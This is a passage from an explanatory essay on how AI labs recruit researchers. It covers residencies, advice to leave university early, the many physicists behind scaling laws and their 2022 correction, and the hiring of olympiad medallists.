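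Applicants still had to be "extremely proficient" in programming, very comfortable with linear algebra, statistics, probability and calculus, and able to carry out complex technical projects on their own. OpenAI preferred people who had also taught themselves the basics of machine learning and had awards, publications or open-source work. Interviews were due to start in January 2026, with several technical assessments over a few weeks.

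A six-month residency lets a lab watch someone do research before deciding whether to keep them, so it doesn't have to rely on a degree instead. OpenAI said only that it might consider some residents for permanent jobs, depending on their performance and the company's needs. It didn't say how many places it had or what share of earlier residents it had kept, so it's hard to judge how important this route is.

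A residency could also have a strong effect on research culture. Residents learn their standards from colleagues at the company that will decide whether they stay, whereas doctoral students learn theirs from a supervisor, rival groups and anonymous reviewers, most of whom have no say in whether a particular company hires them. If socialisation matters, its effects should be clear among residents. Safety fellowships play a similar role in safety research, though usually outside the labs.

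On its *Emerging Talent* page, OpenAI also offers full-time jobs in research, engineering and product to people with up to three years' experience, including those who are self-taught.

### Leaving university early

In November 2026, Noam Brown, one of the main developers of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went further than these programmes and said that promising students should "drop out of university and join the labs now". He called this his most controversial opinion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He said he had already hired people who left university without completing their final undergraduate year, and that they had performed exceptionally well.

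Brown's argument is mainly about timing. He expects rapid progress to continue for the next two years, with AI increasingly helping to build its successors. A student who waits for a degree may therefore miss the period when a new researcher can contribute most. Labs also have models and computing power that no university can offer, so the student might learn more at a lab.

Other people in the industry also doubt the value of a full degree. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) covered Altman's remarks to technology interns that August. Altman left Stanford after two years. A month later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the backers of the Horowitz Andreessen Academy, as Open Magazine's *A College Alternative, a Call for AI Rules* (2026) reported. The academy is a San Francisco alternative to college from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The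 academy's chief executive, Gagan Biyani, told Miller (2026), in *Inside Silicon Valley's bet on a new path to landing a job*, that it was betting on "proof of work", meaning that graduates would show employers what they had built instead of a degree.

Brown's evidence is weaker than it sounds because he described only people OpenAI had chosen to hire, not students who dropped out and never received an offer. Anyone who can get an OpenAI offer before graduating was probably going to do well anyway. At most, his experience supports accepting a job at a lab, perhaps while on leave from university. It is little reason to quit university to look for one. He also has an interest in the answer, since he recruits for a company that competes for these students.

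The forecast of rapid automation can also support the opposite advice. New recruits have usually learned on small, well-defined tasks, and OpenAI says its automated research intern can now do such tasks. If AI takes over beginners' work first, deep knowledge of a subject may be worth more than an early start. Brown acknowledged that progress still depends on human experts for certain tasks.

Visa rules make it harder for foreign students to leave university early. A student visa depends on enrolment, and the H-1B work visa normally requires at least a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. Few of the many researchers who first came to the United States for a doctorate could have followed Brown's advice at the same age. If the labs recruited mainly among students who leave early, their staff in the United States might become less international.

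Brown himself has a PhD from Carnegie Mellon, where he built poker programs that played far better when they had time to compute before acting. That idea later proved valuable to OpenAI, whose o1 model also improves when it has more time to reason before it answers. When the interviewer asked why he hadn't dropped out, Brown replied that he had studied before the current boom. His answer is reasonable, but the doctorate also gave him years to work on a problem that was not central to language models at the time. A student who joins a lab at 20 may learn faster but is less likely to bring in an idea the lab doesn't already have.

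### Does the lack of a PhD show in how labs work?

Company policy seems to shape a lab's habits more than doctoral training does, judging by the cases outsiders can examine. A proper test would require knowing how many PhDs each lab employs, to see whether labs with fewer PhDs publish less and rely less on outside review.

OpenAI became more secretive while people with doctorates, including Sutskever and Schulman, held senior research positions, so a shortage of PhDs doesn't explain the change well. DeepSeek prefers recruits with little work experience, yet it published its work on R1 in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature* in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because several of DeepSeek's authors have doctorates, but both companies appear to publish when it suits their strategy.

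Choosing problems is perhaps the main skill that a PhD teaches, but researchers at a large lab may get little chance to use it. At OpenAI, Chen and Pachocki rank the projects and divide the computing power, regardless of what degrees the people proposing them hold. Google has moved even its most distinguished scientists between projects. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. According to 爱范儿, Google later assigned him to an AI coding team, and he has since left for Anthropic. The same article cites a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google's AI work in science, replied that the science team had broadened its work without changing direction.

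Peer review is harder to replace, but the labs have a partial substitute that suits capabilities research. When someone finds a way to improve a small model, colleagues can test whether it also works on a larger one. This is often faster than journal review, and the result doesn't depend on who had the idea. Safety research has no equally decisive test, because a model that behaves well in every experiment may still behave badly later. A researcher who has spent five years answering hostile reviewers might be quicker to spot weaknesses in an argument that a model is safe, but nobody has yet compared researchers with and without PhDs on that kind of work.

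## Why do labs employ so many physicists, and what did they change?

Physics was by far the most common doctorate among Anthropic's early technical staff. Physicists also led the research at OpenAI that produced the best-known scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. The formula gave labs a reason to spend heavily on larger models, but it also led them to train their models on too little data. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar patterns two years before OpenAI did.

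### How many physicists?

An Anthropic employee once informally counted the PhDs among the company's technical staff. Twelve of the 24 people had one: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a PhD in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people with that degree by the time the employee shared the count. Among the 12 without a PhD, computer science graduates were the largest group.

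The employee didn't say when the count took place. Anthropic had about 35 staff in March 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, so the count of 24 technical staff probably dates from around then or slightly earlier. The count covers one very small company, and the employee doubted that it would generalise to the rest of the field.

*这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, a 2026 article in the Chinese outlet 数智前线, collects rougher figures from Anthropic's founders. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said that two-thirds of the first 15 or so employees had physics PhDs. That would be about ten people, one more than the employee found in a team of 24. Someone may have left, or she may have included people who studied physics without completing a doctorate. In August 2023 her brother Dario, the chief executive, thought the company had perhaps 30 or 40 physicists.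 According to the newsletter Big Technology, Anthropic had tried to stay below 150 employees until about then, so physicists may still have made up a fifth of the company or more.

No newer count is known, nor a comparable one for another lab. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so it would need over 1,000 physicists to keep the share at a fifth. 爱范儿 reported in July 2026 that Anthropic was still recruiting physicists and that OpenAI was hiring people who had studied black holes and string theory.

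### Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei

Three people with physics training worked on OpenAI's scaling law and then co-founded Anthropic. Jared Kaplan had the longest physics career of the three. He earned a doctorate at Harvard, became a professor at Johns Hopkins University and spent 15 years as a theoretical physicist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. He worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, grew frustrated with their slow progress, and began spending part of his time on machine learning in early 2018. Sam McCandlish, who had written his doctoral thesis on quantum gravity at Stanford, joined OpenAI the same year.

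Dario Amodei is harder to classify, because whether he counts as a physicist depends on which of his degrees one considers. He studied physics as an undergraduate and began a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton, but turned to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. For his thesis, he recorded signals from cells in the retina and helped invent a better sensor for doing so. After cancer research at Stanford, he joined Baidu in 2014, then Google, and then OpenAI in 2016. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called himself "originally a biologist".

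### The 2020 scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of zero.

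Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers first varied the shape of the models, making some deep and narrow and others shallow and wide, while holding the number of parameters fixed. The loss changed by only a few percent, so they could ignore shape. They also left out the parameters that merely turn tokens into numbers, because the remaining total gave a cleaner trend. When a model had enough data and training time, its loss followed this formula:

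L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and Nc is a constant of about 88 trillion. The value of Nc depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula is a straight line.

Making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by about 16%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Doubling the size cuts the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for one with 10 billion. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from about 9% to 14%. The figures for 10 billion parameters were predictions, because the largest model in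 the experiments had only 1.5 billion.

Kaplan and his colleagues found similar formulas for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The fits held over about a millionfold range in model size and a 100-millionfold range in computing power, but only about a hundredfold range in data.

This work is typical of physics in several ways. The researchers reduced a complicated system to a few variables and looked for one simple relationship across a huge range. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They hoped someone would find the underlying theory, a "statistical mechanics" to explain the "thermodynamics". According to 数智前线, Kaplan later said that physics had trained him to look for the biggest trends and describe them as precisely as possible.

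Kaplan and colleagues also trusted their formulas far beyond the data. At around a trillion parameters, the formula for computing power predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed, so at least one of them had to fail by that point. They conjectured that this crossing point might mark where a model has learned everything reliable that it can from text, but admitted that its position could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

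### From formula to budget

Labs could also use the formulas to decide how to split a computing budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so on a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in the budget should go to model size. With ten times the computing power, they calculated, a lab should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data.

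OpenAI bet on size that same year with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei led the project, and the company gave it 50–60% of its computing power, according to Big Technology. The model cost tens of millions of dollars.

The formula may have strengthened a belief that Amodei held well before Kaplan measured anything at OpenAI. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote an internal document called "the big blob of compute" around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In it he argued that a few things mattered most, chiefly the size of the model, computing power, the quantity and quality of data, and a suitable training goal, and that other design choices mattered mainly if they got in the way.

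By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was using a scaling law to predict how a training run would turn out. A lab cannot train its largest model repeatedly to find the best settings, because each run costs too much. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after the main run began, the team used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was highly accurate.

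Such forecasts make it easier to ask for large sums. The investor Anjney Midha recalls Amodei saying that Anthropic would need about $500 million to get started. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei put the cost of the most expensive models at about $100 million. He expected that to reach $1 billion the next year and perhaps $10 billion in 2025, and he argued that the scaling laws would continue to hold.

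But a lab can't tell from a lower loss what the model will be able to do. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, "which you don't see outside of physics". He compared specific abilities, such as arithmetic or programming, to the weather on a particular day, which is much harder to forecast than the average. A lab could therefore predict the loss of its next model before training it without knowing whether the model would be dangerous.

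### The 2022 correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the advice to favour size was wrong. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the computing budget and tried models of different sizes. Medium-sized models did best, because very small ones could not learn enough and very large ones used up the budget before they had seen much text.

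They repeated this for nine budgets and checked the trend with two other methods. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a lab should make each about 3.2 times larger.

To test the new rule, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text.

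| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both larger models on a wide range of tests. It also took less compute to run, because the compute needed for each token depends mostly on the number of parameters.

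The earlier error came largely from how the OpenAI team scheduled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Researchers gradually lower this rate during training, and the final loss is lowest when the decline ends at about the same time as the data. The team used one schedule for all its models, so its results for short runs came from models that were only partway through the decline. Those models looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. The distortion was greatest for small compute budgets, where it made the best model size appear too small, so the best size seemed to rise too steeply as budgets grew. Another cause was that many of the OpenAI models were very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

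Kaplan and colleagues had reported that the schedule made little difference to the final results. Ignoring details had let them see the main trend, but this one affected how labs spent their money. The DeepMind team corrected the mistake with the same kind of curve-fitting. Its formula added a fixed term for the randomness of language, which no model can remove, however large. By September 2023 Amodei was describing the corrected rule as the basic logic of scaling laws, so he had accepted the new numbers and still trusted the method.

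Researchers have since revised the correction too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the DeepMind data and questioned the margins of error the team had reported. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model. Many labs therefore train smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, spending more on training to get a model that costs less to run.

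### Did it take physicists?

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported the same kind of straight-line trends in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they roughly doubled the amount of training data at each step and looked for the model size that worked best. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In every area, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change how steeply it fell as data increased.

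The Baidu team also suggested that companies could use the curves to set accuracy targets, decide whether collecting more data was worthwhile, and design computers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the Baidu study as one of the two closest to their own. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes another line of research that built on the Baidu study.

None of the three main papers lists its authors' degrees, so a full comparison would mean tracing more than 40 people. The lead authors trained in different fields. Joel Hestness has a doctorate in computer architecture, the design of processors. Jordan Hoffmann's is in applied mathematics, and Arthur Mensch, who co-led the Chinchilla paper, wrote his thesis on machine learning for brain imaging. Kaplan and McCandlish were theoretical physicists, but they relied on colleagues for the model code and the text. One of those colleagues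 was Alec Radford, who has no doctorate.

Even so, physics had some influence on the Baidu work. The 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues cites theorists who used statistical mechanics in the early 1990s to predict that error would fall as a power of the amount of data, though much faster than it does in practice. The study also cites a speech recognition paper that Amodei worked on at Baidu. Greg Diamos, a co-author of the study, had encouraged Baidu to hire Amodei after reading his code. Amodei told Big Technology that the speech work had a big effect on him "because I saw these very smooth trends".

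The Baidu researchers found that data should grow faster than model size, the OpenAI physicists said it should grow more slowly, and DeepMind said the two should grow together. Baidu's question was somewhat different, since it was looking for the smallest model that could fit a dataset rather than the best use of a computing budget. Still, physics training didn't guarantee the best answer.

The OpenAI team treated computing power as a quantity to plan around, covered a much wider range of sizes than earlier work, and turned the result into a rule for dividing a budget. OpenAI then acted on the idea, while Baidu's AI group fell apart after internal fights over its technology and resources. Sutskever, a computer scientist, also believed strongly in larger models, so OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without Kaplan or McCandlish. The physicists probably made the company more confident about building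 larger models and may have led it to do so sooner, but other people would almost certainly have found the scaling laws without them.

### Why physicists moved to AI

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, the interviewer asked Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI in 2024, whether the influx of physicists was a coincidence, herd behaviour or a sign that they were particularly well suited to the work. Roberts said it was all three.

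Roberts argues that physicists are suited to AI research because they are used to moving quickly between theory and experiment. They propose a simple model, test it, and revise it. AI researchers can work the same way because they can run many experiments on a neural network, and the mathematics is familiar to physicists. Roberts also thinks that very large systems can become simpler to describe, as a gas does when one averages over its molecules. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), by a physicist who moved to Anthropic in 2024, compares AI to the early study of heat. Boyle's law described how pressure and volume are related long before anyone understood what heat was, and it still helped people build engines.

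Amodei puts less weight on physics itself. He told Midha that in a young, fast-moving field, talented generalists can often outperform people with years of experience, and that prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. Physics was "one pool of people where there's a lot of raw talent", and Anthropic's founders knew that pool well. If he is right, equally able mathematicians or chemists might have done just as well. Amodei said the company had statistics showing that hiring physicists worked, but he gave no figures. A useful comparison would also need to include the physicists Anthropic rejected and the people it hired from other fields.

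Anthropic needed engineers more than physicists in March 2022, when Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the company was "very bottle-necked on engineering talent". But she also said that it had done well by hiring accomplished people from other technical fields, and she invited such people to apply for its residency. According to 数智前线, the company had an internal "Physicist Pipeline" that brought in people with strong quantitative skills and taught them machine learning.

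People also left physics because its prospects were poor. Yao wanted a field with more chances for young people, and thought theoretical physics had gone so long without new experiments that it was hard to judge which ideas mattered. Misha Laskin, who later worked on Google's Gemini models, felt while finishing his doctorate that it might take decades to learn whether his research had any effect. Xu Jiang, who went on to work at OpenAI, felt he had been born about a hundred years too late for physics. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, an applied physicist who co-founded an AI company, told Physics Today that he had seen professors spend much of their time on grant proposals (*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, 2026).

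But physicists have been leaving universities for a long time. Roberts said they used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. A shortage of academic jobs can explain why they left, but not why they chose AI labs over banks.

Conditions in American physics have recently worsened. *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026) reports that 29% of foreign citizens who earned US physics PhDs in 2024–25 left the country, up from 16% the year before. Among American citizens, the share rose from 9% to 12%. These changes came years after Anthropic hired its first physicists, so they cannot explain how the trend began. Worsening conditions could even leave San Francisco labs with fewer physicists to recruit, since enrolment in American physics PhDs fell by 8% in 2025 and early figures suggest a larger drop in 2026.

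Friendships help explain why some people joined particular labs. In a conversation that Anthropic published, Kaplan said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend time with more of his friends. Amodei had kept showing him results from AI models until he was persuaded. Amodei has said that several of Anthropic's founders already knew one another from physics. If, as Schneider theorised, the people within an organisation grow more alike, founders who were friends from physics would tend to hire more physicists.

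Physicists who joined later had famous examples to follow. Roberts recalled a partner at Sequoia telling him that physicists in the 1940s went to the Manhattan Project because it was "the place to be", and that OpenAI was now that place. Employers may be copying one another too. 数智前线 reports that the founder of a Chinese internet company asked specifically to interview physicists for AI jobs in 2026. If Anthropic's success impressed that founder, the founder may have credited physics for results that owed as much to money, timing and good engineers.

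The physicists' more recent work at the labs often looks little like physics. Roberts became a core contributor to OpenAI's o1, and Laskin worked on the reward models that score Gemini's answers during training. Not all physicists at the labs share Amodei's confidence in scale. Roberts expected simple scaling to reach its economic limits within about five years, and said he was joining OpenAI because he thought new ideas would matter more.

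Roberts mentioned another motive, though he wasn't sure how seriously anyone took it. A physicist might answer a hard question sooner by improving AI than by working on the question. This makes more sense now than it did in 2024. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. But a physicist can use such a model without joining the company that makes it. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who contributed to the test, runs AI agents around the clock, and OpenAI gives him a free ChatGPT subscription.

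## Why do labs recruit winners of mathematics and programming contests?

Contest results let a lab find strong problem-solvers at 18 or 20, before they have published any research. Medallists are also unusually likely to win scientific prizes later in life, especially in mathematics. But nobody has shown that they make better AI researchers than the other people a lab could hire. Labs also employ fewer of them than their reputation suggests. The largest count so far found 38 olympiad medallists at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic.

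### OpenAI's early-career cohort

On March 19, 2026, OpenAI advertised full-time research jobs for a small group of undergraduates and recent graduates. The advertisement, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), encouraged people who had done well in five named contests to apply. Three are for school students: the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which tests programming. The other two are the Putnam, a mathematics exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

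The jobs paid a base salary of $295,000 plus equity and started on June 3. Recruits were to spend their first month in a bootcamp, where they would learn OpenAI's tools, work on hard research problems with a mentor and meet several teams before joining one permanently. OpenAI did not list a degree among the minimum qualifications. Applicants without a medal could point to research, ambitious projects of their own or success in a challenge OpenAI had hosted.

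In the advert, OpenAI explained its interest in contests by saying that many of its strongest researchers had first distinguished themselves in them, and that it believed "exceptional reasoning ability is one of the strongest predictors of success". It cited no evidence for either statement and is not known to have published any. The first means little without a comparison with the company's weaker researchers, among whom former contestants might be just as common. The second is about reasoning ability, of which a medal is only one sign.

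OpenAI must have wanted these recruits for more than their ability to solve contest problems, because one of its own models had reached a gold-medal score on the IMO eight months earlier. A medal is more useful to the company as a signal, and a convenient one, because results are public and everyone sits the same exam. A recruiter who can't judge a foreign transcript can still understand an IMO score.

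Familiarity with the contests may matter too. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Brockman, Zaremba and Schulman, had taken part in olympiads. People who did well in contests know how hard they are, and may trust a medal more than an outsider would.

### How many medallists work at the labs?

Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, tried to trace about 18,000 people who had won medals in the mathematics, informatics and physics olympiads over 25 years. He found about half of them using a web-searching program he had built with the help of AI (听雨, 2026, *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪*). Among those who had finished their studies, 36% were academics, 22% worked in software and technology, 12% were in finance and 5% had founded companies. Google was the largest employer, with 6%. OpenAI came fifth, with 38 medallists,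 according to a summary of the study (美国创业者, 2026, *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么?*).

The 38 medallists at OpenAI are 0.4% of the roughly 9,000 Das traced. They also make up 0.8% of OpenAI's workforce, which was about 4,500 in 2026. If the medallists Das couldn't find were just as likely to work there, the total would be 76, or 1.7% of the workforce.

The share among researchers could be much higher. Mark Chen put OpenAI's research group at 500 people in 2025, and all 76 medallists would make up 15% of a group that size. The true figure is probably lower, because some medallists work outside research and the group has probably grown. But Das counted only three contests, so the count leaves out Putnam winners without an olympiad medal.

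Medallists can be heavily over-represented at OpenAI and still be a small minority of its staff, because there are so few of them anywhere. Roughly 3 billion people are of an age to have won a medal in the past 25 years, and 18,000 of them did, or about six per million. On Das's count, 38 of OpenAI's 4,500 staff are medallists. That is less than 1% of the staff, but it is equivalent to about 8,400 per million, or about 1,400 times the rate in that age group.

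Comparing OpenAI with the whole world exaggerates its preference for medallists, since most of the world would never apply. MIT is a better comparison. About 12% of the traced medallists studied there as undergraduates, or 43 a year in an intake of just over 1,000. Medallists were about 4% of MIT's undergraduates, a larger share than at OpenAI even if OpenAI's share is doubled. OpenAI's total includes sales staff and lawyers, so this doesn't show that its research teams have a smaller share of medallists than MIT. But some medallists probably reach the labs because the labs recruit at universities that had already admitted them.

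Das's figures have errors in both directions. The researcher Kareem Carr pointed out that successful people are easier to find online, so the untraced half may include fewer OpenAI employees than the traced half. Das accepted this but thought his overall conclusions would hold. He also had great difficulty tracing Chinese names, and China has finished first in the IMO team rankings 25 times, so Chinese medallists at American labs may be missing from his count. Das co-leads a $100 million fund with Anthropic, according to INSEAD's *Deedy Das*, so he is not a neutral observer of the industry, but this seems unlikely to distort a count of employees.

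听雨 also reported that a user of the Chinese site Zhihu had traced everyone on the Chinese and American IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Of the 43 Chinese contestants, 39 went on to a doctorate, 31 of them in mathematics. Twenty had academic jobs, seven worked at trading funds and only five at technology companies. The Chinese contestants who went to Wall Street had all finished a doctorate first, while Americans who left academia tended to leave straight after their first degree. OpenAI's cohort fits the American pattern better.

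In an earlier count, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, the blogger xquant traced only IMO gold medallists, by hand. By July 2025, OpenAI was among their top four employers and was by far the newest company of the four. The two counts overlap, so they are not independent, but both show that OpenAI had become a major employer of medallists well before it advertised for them.

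### Do medals predict research success?

The best evidence on medals and later achievement comes from a paper that Agarwal and fellow economists wrote for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They listed 37,244 people who took part in the five oldest science olympiads between 1959 and 2022, then looked for those names among the 2,125 winners of 126 major scientific prizes from 2010 to 2023. The prizes included the Nobels, the Fields Medal in mathematics and the Turing Award in computing. Olympiad participants made up 5% of the winners.

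To judge whether that was a lot, the economists compared about 21,000 medallists with about 813,000 people who had been undergraduates at ten leading universities. Roughly one in 4,100 of those graduates won a prize, compared with one in 56 IMO gold medallists. The table shows how many times more likely medallists were than graduates to win a prize.

| Olympiad | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
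| Mathematics | 70 | 24 | 9 |
| Informatics | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Physics | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Chemistry and biology medallists won hardly any prizes. IMO participants won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad participants, and all but 11 of theirs were in mathematics. Much of the result therefore shows that people who are exceptional at mathematics at 17 are often still exceptional at it later. The 11 prizes outside mathematics are still more than participants in the informatics or physics olympiads won across all fields.

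A revised version, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), put medallists' share of the most prestigious prizes at 10%, and an IMO gold medallist's chance of winning one at 3%. Such prizes are too rare to show whether someone became a good researcher in the ordinary sense. A doctorate is a less demanding measure. Of the top scorers at the five olympiads in 2000, 58% earned one, with 65% doing so in mathematics and 46% in informatics.

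None of this measures success in AI research. Labs also choose among applicants who already have strong mathematics, good code or published papers, and they test them in interviews. Comparing medallists with random Harvard graduates, who may have studied history, therefore doesn't show whether a medal helps a lab predict who will do good research once it has seen all that. To find out, a company would have to take recruits with and without medals who had done equally well in interviews, and compare their work a few years later. OpenAI could do this with its own records, though the small number of medallists would make the result uncertain.

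The medal itself seems to have little effect on a person's career. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared contestants just above and just below the IMO's medal thresholds and found that those with the better medal were no more likely to pursue a doctorate. So a medal probably reflects abilities and habits that would have shown up anyway.

Some of those abilities come from coaching. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. One group was offered an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and the other got equivalent materials to study alone. Being offered the course raised exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average. The estimated gain was 0.66 for students who stayed fully engaged, but only 15% of those offered the course did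 so. Among the 39 students who later reached the IMO, those offered the course did better on the combinatorics problems but not on the others.

A medal therefore partly measures access to good teaching, and partly a willingness to keep working at very hard problems. A lab may be glad to hire for that persistence, but it will overlook people from places with little coaching. Africa, for example, has nearly a fifth of the world's population but has won only three IMO gold medals.

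Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found that International Mathematical Olympiad participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications than equally talented participants from rich ones. A lab that recruited participants from low-income countries early might give them opportunities they would otherwise lack.

### Contest problems and research problems

The usual objection is that contests reward speed on problems somebody has already solved. An IMO contestant has four and a half hours for three problems and knows that each has a fairly short solution. A researcher must find a question worth asking, and may learn after a year that it has no good answer. The essay *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* says that contests are closer to real mathematics than school lessons are, but calls them "greatly misleading" and objects to the myth of genius that surrounds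 them.

Evan Chen, a mathematician who coaches olympiad students, replied to this kind of criticism in *Against the research vs olympiads mantra* (2016). He said he had only heard it from people belittling medallists. He also disliked an assumption he had noticed among alumni of the American training camp, that the clever ones became research mathematicians and the rest dropped out into software or finance. His reply is a fair defence of the contestants, but it doesn't settle whether contests predict research ability.

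A better reply is the chart of IMO scores against later achievement in mathematics that Chen highlighted in a later post, *A few shockingly linear graphs* (2018). The highest scorers went on to do much better than contestants who were nearly as good, which we would not expect if contests tested only a knack for quick puzzles.

Jacob Tsimerman argues that research and contests have a great deal in common. According to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he thinks solving problems is almost all of mathematical research. Tsimerman won IMO gold medals in 2003 and 2004, the second with a perfect score. On the day he received the Fields Medal in July 2026, he said he would soon join OpenAI to work on AI safety. He excelled at both contests and research, and a gold medallist who struggled in graduate school might describe the relationship differently.

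Research at a large lab may suit former contestants better than academic mathematics does, since senior staff decide which projects go ahead. But contest answers are either right or wrong, so former contestants, like some engineers, may not have learned to tell a real improvement from one due to chance.

### The 2025 olympiad project

OpenAI's result on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 may be a case of contest skill shaping research. Alex Wei, who led the project, has a gold medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. His model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and had to write full proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points.

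But the other two members of the core team, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, had no such background. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown said he had majored in mathematics but never really did competition mathematics, and that he couldn't grade the model's proofs. Hsu said the same of herself. The team hired former IMO medallists from outside the company, and three of them marked each proof.

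Wei's experience with game-playing AI may have mattered more than his medal. He had worked on CICERO, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy. Like Brown's poker programs, it took years to build and could play only one game. The team didn't want to build another program like that, so it looked for general methods, including letting a model reason for much longer and running many attempts in parallel. Wei had the main idea, which he worked out about six months before the contest, and the team's final effort took two months. Some colleagues were sceptical, and one thought the chance of a gold medal was less than a third.

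The goal didn't come from Wei either. Altman had put IMO gold on a slide for investors in 2021, and Brown asked Wei about it in Wei's first week at the company. Wei thought it was very unlikely to happen in 2025.

Contests might have influenced more than one project. The labs have long tested their models on mathematics problems, moving from school arithmetic to the AIME and then the USAMO, two exams that help select the American IMO team. They have also trained models heavily on mathematics and programming. Researchers who grew up on contest problems might think of them as the best test of intelligence.

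A simpler explanation is that these tasks are easier to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. The lab needs an easy way to decide which attempts to reward. A computer can compare a number with the correct answer or run a program against test cases, but it can't judge an essay or a business plan as easily. Contests also supply thousands of hard problems with known answers, and human scores to compare with the model's.

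The models' weaknesses fit this second explanation better. A commenter in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* noted that OpenAI's models had historically been much better at problems with numerical answers than at proofs. IMO contestants write proofs, so a lab that was simply following its medallists' tastes should have worked on proofs early. Instead, the models were strongest where a computer could mark the answers. Programming contests are a partial exception, because computers mark those too and contestants are used to automatic tests.

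The main purpose of the IMO project was to get beyond problems with easily checked answers, the kind that informatics contests set. Wei, the informatics medallist who led it, told Sequoia Capital that earlier reinforcement learning had focused more on tasks with verifiable rewards, and that the team was excited by progress on tasks that are hard to verify. They chose ordinary language over Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics.

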